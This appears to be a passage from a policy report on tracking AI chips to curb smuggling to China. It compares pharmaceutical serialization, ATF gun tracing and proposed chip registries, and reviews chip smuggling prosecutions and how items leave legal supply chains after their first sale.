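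The wholesaler Morris & Dickson reports in *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers* that by November 2027 small pharmacies will have to exchange sales data electronically, check suspect packages, answer other firms' verification requests and support tracing of individual packages. If that date holds, the last part of the system will start 14 years after the law passed.

Each firm has to connect its computers to those of its suppliers and customers and make sure their records match, which is harder than scanning a barcode. A pharmacy with two technicians has nobody to do that. If the data for a delivery are missing or don't match, the pharmacy may have to set aside a medicine that a patient needs. FDA has so far accepted incomplete records to avoid that risk. A regulator of AI chips would also have to choose between accepting a faulty record and holding up a delivery whenever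 the paperwork for a $300,000 server was wrong, though nobody's health would depend on the delivery.

### European medicines check in and check out

The European system records little between the manufacturer and the pharmacy. Manufacturers send their serial numbers to a central hub, which passes each one to the national databases of the countries where the pack will be sold. The pharmacist's scan then marks the number as used. Wholesalers scan only the riskier packs, such as returns and those bought from someone other than the manufacturer or its appointed distributor. Most countries started in February 2019, but Italy and Greece, which already had their own systems, had until February 2025.

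A query takes one scan and about a second. A European pharmacy needs a connection to only one national database, whereas an American pharmacy needs one for every supplier, which probably helps explain why Europe kept to its start date better than the United States did. But the European database doesn't list a pack's owners, so it could expose the fake Ozempic pens in 2023 but not show who had handled them.

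This design would do little for AI chips. Its last step works because a pharmacist dispenses a pack once, in a country with pharmacy inspectors, and the pack doesn't change hands again. A data center can use a chip for five years and then sell it, and a smuggling investigator would want to see that sale.

### How small errors add up

Any search that goes from firm to firm needs every link to be intact. Suppose a chip passes from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and an end user, which makes four transfers. If the parties record each transfer correctly 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that the whole chain is intact is

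0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If firms recorded each transfer correctly 95 percent of the time, about 185 of every 1,000 chips that changed hands four times would have a gap or error in their records. After ten transfers, only about 60 percent of chips would have complete and correct records. For 95 percent of chips to have such records after four transfers, firms would need to record each transfer correctly about 98.7 percent of the time.

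Recording errors affect some designs more than others. If 95 percent of entries are correct, a central registry that only has to identify the current holder would be right for 95 percent of chips, because it depends only on the latest entry. The European medicine system needs two correct entries, one at each end of the supply chain, so it would be right about 90 percent of the time.

It also helps if both the seller and the buyer report each transfer. If each files a correct record 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one transfer in 400. In 99 percent of four-step chains, every step would then have at least one correct record, and officials could investigate any transfer where the two reports differ.

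All of this concerns mistakes by careless clerks, but a reseller and a shell company can agree on the same false story, and their matching reports would then make it look more reliable.

### What firms and BIS know about AI chips today

No single organization has a list of AI chips and their holders. Nvidia's records of keys, the server maker's records of boards and the distributor's invoices are separate, and each generally shows only that firm's own customer. Records of later sales depend on resellers and buyers, some of whom have reason to hide the next sale.

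Grunewald and Fist think the larger sellers probably already track most of what a registry would need. But each seller's records cover only its own sales, not any later resale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, says some chip companies ban their customers from reselling and audit their distributors' sales data, but it does not name the companies.

Nvidia says it has now identified "substantially" all of the chips at Megaspeed, which suggests that it can match chips to a large customer, at least with that customer's help. Nobody requires it to do this routinely or to give BIS the results.

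BIS knows less. Companies that ship goods from the United States file an electronic declaration with the value, destination and buyer, but no serial numbers. Many AI servers never pass through the United States because factories in Asia and Mexico build and ship them directly. License applications name the end user, but they used to be rare for the most advanced chips because the rules either banned a sale outright or allowed it without a license. The license requirements that BIS imposed in November 2026 on shipments to Malaysia and four other countries should bring in more names, though each application describes a planned sale, not where the chips are a year later.

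CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) said that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips are supposed to be. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) made a similar complaint about exporters and Commerce Department officials. Money is part of the reason. In July 2026, IAPS described BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and judged that even the $450 million the White House has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not close the gap.

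### Proposals for a chip registry

An earlier paper by Grunewald and Fist, published by CNAS in 2023, proposed a central registry of exported AI chips. BIS would grant export licenses almost automatically if the exporter supplied data for the registry. Owners would then have to report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random from the registry and ask their owners to produce them, so inspectors would also use the registry to know which chips they should find.

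The paper estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million, mostly to set up the registry, with BIS inspectors doing the checks as part of their existing work. A full program would cost about $11 million a year. Nearly all of that would pay for 33 staff, 30 of them in offices around the world, at an assumed $300,000 each. Checking would therefore cost far more than keeping the list. The estimate leaves out what companies would spend on reporting.

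In 2025 the same authors proposed a leaner requirement to notify BIS of transfers, which they say BIS could introduce under its existing powers and budget. They modeled their draft regulation on a rule for thermal imaging cameras. It would cover changes of location or ownership that involve a foreign place or company and more than 100 items in any three months. The previous owner would send BIS a spreadsheet with each item's serial number, the new owner's name, address and telephone number, the same details for whoever runs the site, and the dates of the move. The owner would also have to report any lost items.

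The draft counts items under export category 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain the chips, while the chips themselves fall under 3A090. If an "item" can be an eight-chip server, 100 items could hold 800 chips. The threshold also leaves out small traders. In the authors' survey of news reports, a typical Chinese seller of smuggled chips handled about 200 a year, and they warn that smugglers can combine many small orders into one large cluster.

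A report would be due by the end of the month after the transfer, so BIS might not learn of a March 1 sale until April 30. The 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case left for China some weeks after they arrived, so a report filed on the deadline could have listed a data center they had already left.

Even so, the notice would have given BIS a buyer's name, an address and a list of serial numbers to check, which it lacked. An honest seller would have reported the sale to the shell company, which presumably would not have reported moving the chips on. BIS would then have had a record that 2,400 chips should be at a particular site in Malaysia, and their absence would have been evidence of a violation. Without such a record, an inspector has to already know which data center to visit.

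The draft requires only the previous owner to report a transfer. Asking the buyer to confirm it would catch more honest mistakes, as the arithmetic above suggests. It would also create a statement in the buyer's name that investigators could later show to be false.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies could set up a minimal registry with reports from only six companies. These are Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would record the making of most advanced chips and the holdings of several of the biggest owners, with far fewer firms than the 231,066 gun dealers that ATF has had to deal with. But diverted chips have mostly passed through companies not on that list, such as Supermicro, Dell and the distributors they sell to. The six reports would give only a rough total of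 the chips that had gone to everyone else.

Belfield's next step is a chain of custody, a paper trail that makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a chip that turns up in the wrong place. This gives a company a reason to be careful about its buyers and to report its sales, since an unreported sale leaves it liable for whatever the buyer does. A chain of custody works best on firms with assets and a reputation. A shell company has neither, so the responsibility would need to extend to the firm that sold to it.

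*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways for governments to halt the training of dangerously powerful AI models. This requires knowing who has the chips, so the paper also proposes a worldwide tracking system. Manufacturers would report their production and sales to an international body. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier, and a central database would record its owners, transfers, location and declared use. Auditors would compare these entries with factory logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large buyers.

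They compare this chain of custody to the systems that track pharmaceuticals. The comparison is somewhat discouraging, since the American system covers one country, began with the industry's cooperation and is still incomplete after 13 years. They acknowledge that companies make millions of chips a year, that the chips are easy to move and that most have ordinary uses, and they conclude that tracking would have to be automatic. Chips are in some ways easier to track than medicines, because only a few companies make them and each chip is worth enough to justify a careful record.

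A registry also needs a starting count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest first locating existing chips, through owners' declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitoring the chips. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because developers can increasingly spread the training of one model over several sites and because so few companies make the chips. Their proposal is for an agreement that governments want to verify. A US registry would have no such declarations or inspections for chips already in China, so its starting count would omit them.

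### Objections from owners and other governments

Gun registries provoke so much opposition because they list private people and what they keep at home. A chip registry would mostly list companies, and a threshold of 100 items would exclude nearly every individual. The bigger concern is commercial secrecy. A complete list would show how much computing power each AI company has, where it is and how fast it is growing. Rivals could use that information to guess at the company's plans. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would be interested in the addresses.

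Under the Grunewald and Fist draft, companies would email these spreadsheets to BIS, whose technology IAPS calls outdated. A serious version would need a secure system, which would cost more than the proposal allows for.

The European medicine system's rules let a company see the data it generated and whether a given pack's number is still active, but not other firms' sales. National authorities can see more when they investigate. A chip registry could similarly let Nvidia learn which country the chip with a given serial number should be in, while letting only officials see who owns it. That would protect companies from each other, but a foreign company would still have to trust the US government with its data.

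Foreign governments may like the reporting requirement even less than companies do. The draft counts a move between two buildings of the same firm as a change of location. A Malaysian cloud company that shifted 150 servers across Kuala Lumpur would have to report it to Washington, even if the servers were legal and nobody had sold any. Grunewald and Fist expect foreign distributors to comply because they could face heavy penalties or lose their supply of chips. But BIS can act on either threat only if it learns of an unreported move, and a list of voluntary filings won't reveal one until somebody goes to check.

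## Tracing a recovered item back to its source

Sales records help trace an item only once somebody has its serial number. In a US gun trace, that number comes from a gun that police have already recovered.

ATF reports that it processed nearly 655,000 requests to trace guns in fiscal year 2025. It may trace a gun only for an agency investigating a crime, so neither an academic nor a manufacturer curious about its wholesalers can request a trace.

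### How police trace a gun

Suppose police in Cleveland search a car and find a 9mm pistol under a seat. They send ATF a request, usually through a website called eTrace. The request lists the pistol's maker, type, caliber and serial number, where they found it, the offense they are investigating, and the name and date of birth of whoever had it.

ATF staff check the description and search the agency's existing files. Another police force may have asked about the same pistol, or a dealer may have reported it stolen, and a match can save most of the remaining work.

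If nothing matches, staff have to go from firm to firm, from the manufacturer down to the shop. To speed this up, many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers have joined NTC Connect, a free program that lets ATF staff search their electronic sales records. Staff can search only by serial number, and the records stay with the firm.

Once the shop names its customer, ATF sends the Cleveland police that name and the chain of sales, which completes the trace. That customer is the last recorded purchaser, unless the pistol later went back through a dealer whose records ATF can get. To learn what happened to the pistol next, police have to find the customer and ask.

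ATF can complete an urgent trace in hours. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his rifle behind. ATF (2026) credits an urgent trace with identifying the buyer, Robert Crimo III, whom police had not suspected until then. They arrested him the same day. Only about 1 percent of trace requests between 2017 and 2021 were urgent.

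### How often a trace finds a purchaser

ATF identified a purchaser for 79.8 percent of the guns that police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing, up from 74.7 percent for 2017. *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing*, a 2001 study by Cook and Braga, reports a figure of about 54 percent in 1999.

ATF also publishes a higher success rate, which counts a trace as "completed" once the agency has confirmed the manufacturer or importer, even if it never learns who bought the gun. By that measure, it completed 84 percent of the requests it received in 2021. A leaflet from October 2026 says roughly 75 percent of requests produce a lead police can use, but doesn't define a lead. Anyone who sets a target for chip traces would need to specify which of these measures they mean.

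Traces fail for fairly ordinary reasons. The categories below changed a little between the two periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Why no purchaser was found | 1999 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete information in the request | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Dealer's record missing or unobtainable | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Gun too old | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Damaged or incomplete serial number | 10.9% | 2.5% |
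| Other, including guns sold to police or the military | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| All failures | 46.5% | 22.9% |

Faulty descriptions from police have been the largest cause of failed traces in recent years, and better training can fix this. Some of the improvement since 1999 also came from a change at ATF, which until that year didn't normally trace guns made before 1990 unless police specifically asked.

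Missing dealer records are more worrying. A careless dealer may have lost the entry, but a dishonest one may have sold the gun off the books. Cook and Braga point out that such a sale usually shows up in the data as a failed trace, so the failures include some of the cases investigators most want to solve.

Success also varies by place. ATF found a purchaser for 88 percent of the guns from Milwaukee between 2017 and 2021 but only 58 percent of those from San Diego. Unmarked homemade guns probably explain part of California's low rate.

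### From the purchaser to the person with the gun

Finding the purchaser doesn't usually mean finding the person who had the gun. ATF compared the two for guns recovered in 2022 and 2023. Out of every 100 guns that police submitted, the results were roughly these:

| Result | Guns out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No purchaser found | 20 |
| The purchaser had the gun | 10 |
| Somebody else had the gun | 45 |
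| Purchaser found, but police don't know who had the gun | 25 |

In the 45 cases, the buyer had sold the gun, given it away, lost it to a thief or bought it for somebody else. Police still have to find out whether the buyer is a witness or a possible supplier.

In the 10 cases where the names match, police generally have that person already, so the trace mostly confirms that he bought the gun himself. A trace can do more in the 25 cases where police have a gun and no suspect, as in Highland Park. If the purchaser had the gun as often in those cases as in the ones where police know both names (10 out of 55), he would be the person police are looking for in four or five of the 25. That is only a guess, since people who leave guns behind may differ from people police catch with them.

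A chip trace would start without a known user even more often. Someone who finds an H100 for sale in Shenzhen learns at most the seller's name, and the seller may never have dealt with the firm that first bought the chip.

### Time-to-crime

A trace gives police a name, and thousands of traces together can show how guns leave legal trade. The most common measure for this is *time-to-crime*, the time between a gun's last known sale by a licensed dealer and its recovery by police. If a shop sold the Cleveland pistol in March 2022 and police found it in January 2023, its time-to-crime is ten months.

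ATF treats a time-to-crime of under three years as a possible sign of trafficking. A straw purchaser passes a gun on quickly, so it tends to be nearly new when police find it, while a burglar takes whatever is in the house, often an old gun. The median time-to-crime was 4.2 years in 2017, 2.1 years in 2021 and 2.9 years in 2023.

Traced guns tend to be newer than the guns dealers have sold overall, which suggests that criminals don't mostly use stolen guns. Critics of ATF's efforts against trafficking have argued that theft alone could supply criminals, since thieves were taking more than half a million guns a year from homes and cars around the time Cook and Braga wrote. If criminals relied mostly on theft, the ages of traced guns should match the ages of all guns sold. ATF compared the two and found that guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 percent of dealers' sales between 2003 and 2022, but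 22 percent of the traced guns that police recovered in 2023, more than three times the share a random draw would give.

This is good evidence that recent sales feed crime, but it can't show that dealers or straw purchasers did anything wrong. Cook and Braga suggest that new guns may circulate more, while older ones sit in closets. They also think that criminals tend to use a gun soon after getting it, whatever its age. Americans bought about 20 million guns from dealers in 2020, up from 12 million in 2019, so some of the fall in time-to-crime by 2021 must be due to the larger number of new guns.

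The equivalent for chips would be the time between a chip's sale and its appearance in China. A gap of a few weeks, as with the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia, would suggest that the buyer had planned the diversion when placing the order. A gap of three years could mean that the chip was resold in an ordinary second-hand sale and diverted later. Because the rules keep changing, investigators would also need the export date to know whether the export was illegal.

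### Which dealers the traces point to

Cook and Braga report that in 1998, 1.2 percent of licensed dealers accounted for 57 percent of the traces that found a purchaser. That was about 1,000 shops, so it made sense for ATF to look at them first.

ATF has also used trace counts to demand more information from dealers. A dealer with 25 or more guns traced in a year, each within three years of its sale, had to report regularly on the used guns it bought, without naming its customers. An ordinary trace usually finds only the first retail sale, so these reports helped identify a later one. Dealers reported 10.6 million used guns between 2000 and 2021.

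A simple count of traces is unfair to big shops, however. Suppose one shop sells 5,000 guns a year and police trace 50 of them soon after sale, while another sells 200 and police trace 20. Only the first shop exceeds the 25-trace limit, yet the second shop's guns are ten times as likely to turn up in crime. Luck also affects the count. If every gun had the same half-percent chance of a quick trace, a shop selling 1,000 a year would average five quick traces, but it could easily have two one year and eight the next.

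To correct for size, researchers need to know how many guns each dealer sells, and in most states they don't. In California, where they did, 13 percent of dealers made 88 percent of handgun sales in the late 1990s, and the shops that sold the most also had the most traces. Shops with similar sales still differed a good deal in their number of traces, though the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the differences. A high count is a reason to visit a shop, but it doesn't prove the dealer did anything wrong, because even an honest dealer in a high-crime neighborhood will have more traces than one who sells mostly to hunters.

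### Which guns get traced

Trace data cover only guns that police recover and decide to submit to ATF, and that ATF then succeeds in tracing, as Cook and Braga explain.

More crime guns go untraced because police never recover them than for any other reason. Cook and Braga estimate that police recovered only about a tenth of the guns used in murders in 1999, and presumably a smaller share of those used in robberies and assaults. Which guns police recover depends on how they work. Chicago's police have long searched hard for people carrying guns illegally, so they seize more guns than the city's size and crime rate would predict. In the cities that Cook and Braga studied, about two-thirds of the recovered handguns came from offenses such as illegal carrying, and only 13 percent came from specific violent crimes. They compare using recovered guns to study all crime guns to using people who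 are arrested to study all criminals.

Police used to submit a gun for tracing mainly when they thought it would help solve a particular case. By 1999, several dozen cities were submitting every gun they confiscated. Doing so removes most of the bias at this step within those cities, but dealers who supply other places rarely appear in the trace data.

The last filter favors newer guns with intact serial numbers. Of the handguns ATF traced for these cities in 1999, 32 percent had been sold less than three years before. After Cook and Braga adjusted for guns too old to trace, the share fell to 27 percent.

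Researchers can sometimes check whether a trend in gun recoveries is real. In California, police recovered 65 crime guns per 100,000 people in 2010 and 107 in 2021, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*. Handgun recoveries nearly doubled while recoveries of rifles and shotguns stayed flat. If the only change had been better reporting by police, recoveries of both kinds should have risen.

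The bias in which items get recovered would be much worse for chips. Epoch AI's count of known smuggling cases includes both bulk diversions to large data centers and small dealers with a few hundred chips. The small dealers advertise, so theirs are the serial numbers an outsider might see. Tracing those chips could make small dealers look like the main problem even if most of the computing power had gone through two or three large buyers.

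### When Congress restricted the data

Trace data can also put pressure on dealers directly if the public can see which ones sell the most crime guns. Since 2003, annual spending laws have stopped ATF from releasing most of this information. People call the restrictions the Tiahrt amendments, after Todd Tiahrt, the Kansas congressman who introduced them.

The best-known test of their effect is *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns*, a 2012 study by Daniel Webster, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues. They counted the guns that police recovered within a year of their sale by one store in the Milwaukee area, which had been a leading source of the city's crime guns. This number fell by 68 percent when the store stopped selling cheap, low-quality handguns. After the 2003 law took effect, it rose by 203 percent, roughly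 tripling.

The study covers only one store in one city, and a comparison over time can't rule out the effects of other local changes. The 2003 law also gave dealers other protections, so secrecy may not be the only cause. During the earlier fall, while the store held back, quick diversions from other dealers rose by 43 percent, which suggests that some buyers went elsewhere.

An earlier study, *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006), gives some support to the idea that dealers respond to scrutiny. Police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover buyers into gun shops, and the cities then sued some of the shops. The study compared recoveries of new guns before and after with those in other cities. Recoveries fell by nearly half in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but didn't clearly change in Gary. However, stings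 and lawsuits put much more pressure on dealers than a published list does.

Researchers have had little chance to repeat the Milwaukee test because it requires data on individual dealers, and the restriction still keeps most trace data from the public. Everytown's *Repeal Restrictions on Gun Trace Data* argues for ending it. Later work relies largely on totals by state, which can help a legislature but can't show which dealers sold the guns. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states*, which covers 2010 to 2017, found that states with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer other states and received them from more.

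It seems plausible that publicity restrained the Milwaukee store, but one store is thin evidence for a general rule. The idea is still worth considering for chips because several sellers are large public companies. Supermicro's share price fell 20 percent the day after prosecutors unsealed charges against three people accused of diverting its servers, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). Publishing which distributors' chips keep turning up in China could worry firms like that, though it wouldn't worry a shell company.

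### How the chip prosecutions began

American officials seldom get hold of a smuggled chip in China, yet prosecutors have charged people in a growing number of chip cases. In the public accounts, no investigator starts with a chip found in China and traces it back to its source. The evidence comes mainly from paperwork, private messages and signs that a buyer was suspicious.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, from March 2026, gives the fullest account of a seller's suspicions. In October 2023 a man who said he represented a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware firm and certified that they weren't going to China. During a compliance review he asked the seller to copy two associates into an email. The seller noticed that one of them ran a company based in China and that nobody from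 the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and failed. Neither that sale nor a second order for 500 servers went through.

No server from either order shipped, so there was nothing to trace. Prosecutors relied on what the three defendants allegedly wrote to each other, including a warning not to mention China. The Justice Department doesn't say when investigators first heard of the deal. In its account, the firms' checks are the earliest sign of trouble, but somebody else may have tipped off the government.

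Other cases also rest on buyers and paperwork. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Tampa case in which the supposed buyer of the chips was a real estate company that, prosecutors said, had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, and the papers looked valid because neither destination required a license at the time. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the alleged smuggling as relying on false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

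Insiders can also supply a believable customer and answer the compliance team's questions, so the official record of a sale may look better than an honest one. The Supermicro case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion, and two of the three defendants had senior jobs at the company. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

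A good lead helps only if an agency is willing to pursue it. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, December 2026) quoted a source as saying that chip cases had "died inside Commerce", BIS's parent department, and reported that its investigators had turned to the FBI. These allegations come from unnamed people, but if they are right, some cases failed for reasons that no tracing system would fix.

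### What a chip's serial number could show

A serial number could still strengthen a case that began some other way. If agents seize a server in a Houston warehouse, the board numbers can show that a distributor sold the same equipment to a named buyer three weeks earlier. In the Houston investigation into relabelled chips, agents seized equipment and cash that the Justice Department valued at more than $50 million when it announced the case. They seized those chips before the chips could leave the country, which made tracing easy but less necessary.

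For chips already in China, an investigator would have to settle for weaker evidence.

| Where the number comes from | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A seized chip or server | Which firm sold it and to whom, and whether its key matches its label | Officials rarely seize one after it reaches China |
| A photograph, such as one in a seller's advertisement | Which sale to look into | The picture may be old, copied or altered, and may not show where the chip is |
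| A repair or warranty request | That somebody has the chip and wants it fixed, with an address for its return | A holder who knows the chip is illegal can use an independent repairer |

Photographs are probably the easiest to collect, because sellers advertise online and a careful buyer may well ask to see the label before paying. A seller who expects investigators to look will cover the number or show the number from a different board. Labels seen in person can also be wrong. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have a recording that allegedly shows people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before an inspection.

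Repair requests are more reliable, because customers often send in the faulty part and the maker can read its key. A company that unknowingly bought a diverted chip might send it in, but smugglers' customers mostly don't need the maker's help. Reuters reported in 2025 that small firms in Shenzhen were already repairing banned Nvidia chips. A maker would also learn less if it refused every request from China without first recording the chip's serial number.

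Investigators would learn more from one verified chip serial number than from one gun trace, because chips are sold in bulk. A gun trace usually leads to one gun, or a few if the buyer bought several at once. One verified number from the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian case would have given investigators reason to suspect the other 2,399 and anything else the same buyer had ordered. A few dozen numbers from different sellers in China might be enough to show that one distributor kept appearing, provided that investigators compared its share of those numbers with its share of all sales. Without that comparison, Supermicro would probably rank near the top just because it sells so many servers.

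No office currently traces chips this way. US export rules require companies to keep their records for five years and hand them over when officials ask, but no rule like the 24-hour deadline for gun dealers covers every firm in the chain, and many of those firms are abroad. NTC Connect would be a sensible model for Nvidia and the server makers. An official could enter one serial number and get back one buyer, without the companies handing over their customer lists. If the buyer is a shell company, investigators would still need to find out who set it up and who paid.

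## Following items after the first sale

Most tracking schemes stop recording at a fixed point. An American gun shop, for example, stops once the customer leaves with the gun. Anyone who wants to divert an item can wait until it has passed that point, or have somebody else buy it so that person's name is the last one recorded.

| Item | Last event that somebody must record | How items leave legal hands after that |
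|---|---|---|
| Guns, in most US states | A licensed dealer's sale to a customer | Handover by a straw purchaser, private resale, theft |
| US medicines | The pharmacy's purchase | Patients selling their medicine |
| EU medicines | The scan that checks a pack out | Theft from a hospital's stock |
| AI chips | Each firm's own sale to its customer | Resale through brokers, or renting the chips out |

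### Guns after they leave the shop

ATF asked its agents how guns had reached criminals in the trafficking investigations they ran between 2017 and 2021. The agents could name at least one channel in 8,373 cases, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*. The last two columns of the table below come from Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence*, which uses figures from the same study.

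| Channel | Share of investigations | Average guns per investigation | Investigations linked to a shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing without a license | 40.7% | 20 | 16% |
| Straw purchases | 39.5% | 11 | 24% |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 17.3% | 14 | 7% |
| Theft from private owners | 7.9% | not given | not given |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some cases involved several channels.

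In a straw purchase, the shop's paperwork names the person who bought the gun at the counter. In April 2023 a man in South Carolina bought four identical 9mm pistols, paying partly with a credit card in the name of a friend whose felony conviction barred him from buying guns. Fifteen days later, someone used one of the pistols in a shooting in Boston. A trace would have led police to the man who bought the pistols, but they would have had to find the friend by other means.

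An unlicensed dealer also buys from a shop, but he doesn't yet know who his customers will be. One man in Alabama bought 224 handguns from a single store in 11 months and sold them through Facebook, where he got around the ban on gun sales by advertising "gun boxes". He admitted that he didn't ask buyers for identification. Tracing any of the guns would lead only to him.

Selling guns as a business without a license is a crime, but a private owner can legally sell a gun to a neighbor, and federal law doesn't require the owner to check the buyer or record the sale. ATF's figures cover trafficking, so they leave out lawful private sales and can't show how many crime guns changed hands that way.

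The 7.9 percent figure probably greatly understates theft from private owners, because local police investigate those thefts and ATF has no direct jurisdiction over them. ATF's figures cover only the cases it chose to work on, much as trace data cover only the guns that police recovered.

Dealers who knowingly traffic guns were involved in almost 9 percent of the investigations in ATF's 2000 report and 1.6 percent in the later study. ATF suggests that better screening of applicants, better regulation or better business practices could explain the drop, though the two studies used different methods.

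### Recording private sales

Roughly 20 US states require a background check for at least some private gun sales. The seller and buyer usually have to meet at a licensed dealer, who runs the check and records the sale as if it were the dealer's own. The evidence on whether this reduces diversion is mixed.

*Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2009) compared traced guns from 54 cities. Cities in states that regulated private handgun sales had less diversion of guns from in-state shops. But states with such laws differ from other states in many ways, so a change within one state is more informative. Missouri required a permit from the local sheriff for every handgun purchase, including private ones, until it repealed the requirement in 2007. Webster's group found that the share of Missouri's traced crime guns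 that came from in-state shops rose from a little over half to about 70 percent in the following years. Criminals had apparently relied more on guns from other states before the repeal. The permit law also covered sales by shops, so the rise can't be attributed to private sales alone.

Studies of laws that only require background checks on private sales are less encouraging. California adopted one in 1991, and Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues found no change in its rates of gun homicide or suicide over the next ten years compared with similar states. Deaths are an imprecise measure of diversion, but another study by the same group suggests that results may be weak because many people don't comply. Three states began to require checks on private sales in 2013 and 2014, which should have increased the number of background checks if people had obeyed. The number rose by 22 to 34 percent in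 Delaware, depending on the type of gun, but didn't measurably change in Colorado or Washington.

A rule that owners must report resales therefore won't necessarily produce reports, though Delaware's results show that it can. A chip regulator should plan to measure compliance from the start, for example by comparing the number of reported resales with the number of used servers that brokers advertise.

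### HIV medicine bought back from patients

American tracking records for prescription drugs end when the pharmacy receives the medicine. The law doesn't count dispensing to a patient as a sale that anyone has to report, which seems reasonable because the patient is supposed to use up the medicine.

HIV medicines can be worth more to resellers than to the patients who receive them. A month's bottle can cost around $3,000, and an insurer or public program usually pays for it. According to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2021), collectors in a resale network bought bottles from patients, some of whom they found through the dating app Grindr. Members of the network removed the patients' details, refilled and resealed the bottles, and sold them with forged histories to wholesalers. Pharmacies then dispensed them to other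 patients. Some bottles contained the wrong HIV drug, painkillers or pebbles.

Gilead Sciences, which makes several of the leading HIV drugs, sued a network of about 140 companies and people in 13 states, alleging that they had sold pharmacies 85,247 such bottles worth more than $250 million. One defendant was Safe Chain Solutions, a licensed wholesaler in Maryland. Its owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, bought more than 28,000 bottles from black-market suppliers for $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. One supplier testified that he had shipped some in a diaper box he found on the street.

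At the time, wholesalers still had to pass along a history of each bottle's earlier sales, and the Boyds knew what one should contain. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* reproduces messages from the trial. In August 2020, Charles Boyd told a supplier to list the manufacturer first, then an authorized distributor, a wholesaler and the pharmacy. That October, his business partner, Adam Brosius, joked to him about some disputed histories: "just fill in whatever info you want".

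The serial numbers on the bottles wouldn't have helped much. Many were genuine Gilead bottles with genuine codes, and American rules don't require pharmacists to retire a code when they dispense the medicine, so the manufacturer would probably have confirmed the code as valid. In Europe, the second pharmacy's scan should have shown that another pharmacy had already dispensed the pack.

Pharmacies and patients noticed the problem first. By August 2020, pharmacies were complaining of bottles with the wrong drugs in them. One patient unknowingly took an antipsychotic and was unconscious for 24 hours. Safe Chain's director of compliance repeatedly raised concerns, but the brothers ignored her. In April 2021, Gilead told the company's lawyers that, judging by the histories, none of the Gilead medicine it held was legitimate. Safe Chain kept buying for about five more months.

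In 2023 Judge Ann Donnelly rejected an argument by Scripts, another wholesaler in the litigation, that real Gilead medicine with a false history was merely "gray market" stock, not counterfeit. She held that the false histories made the bottles materially different from genuine ones, as IPWatchdog's *Gilead Wins Injunction in Counterfeit HIV Meds Case* (2023) reports, and she kept a freeze on the defendants' assets. Safe Chain settled with Gilead in February 2024, giving up $2.7 million and accepting a ban on dealing in Gilead products.

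The criminal case took longer. A jury convicted the Boyds in October 2025, and in March 2026 a judge sentenced Charles to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18. Brosius, who had pleaded guilty, got about eight years. The brothers must also forfeit $21.85 million, and the case is under appeal. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) attributes the long sentences much more to the wire fraud counts than to the counts for shipping unsafe medicine. Prosecutors had to prove that the brothers deliberately deceived their customers, and could do so largely because the false paperwork and messages had survived.

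### Cancer medicine stolen from Italian hospitals

In April 2014 the European Medicines Agency warned that thieves had stolen vials of Herceptin, an expensive breast cancer drug, in Italy, and that tampered vials had turned up in Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom. Batch numbers on some vials didn't match their boxes, and some vials held liquid, though Herceptin is supplied as a powder. The thieves had mainly targeted hospitals. Transcrime, a research center in Milan, found that about one Italian hospital in ten had reported a theft of medicines between 2006 and 2013.

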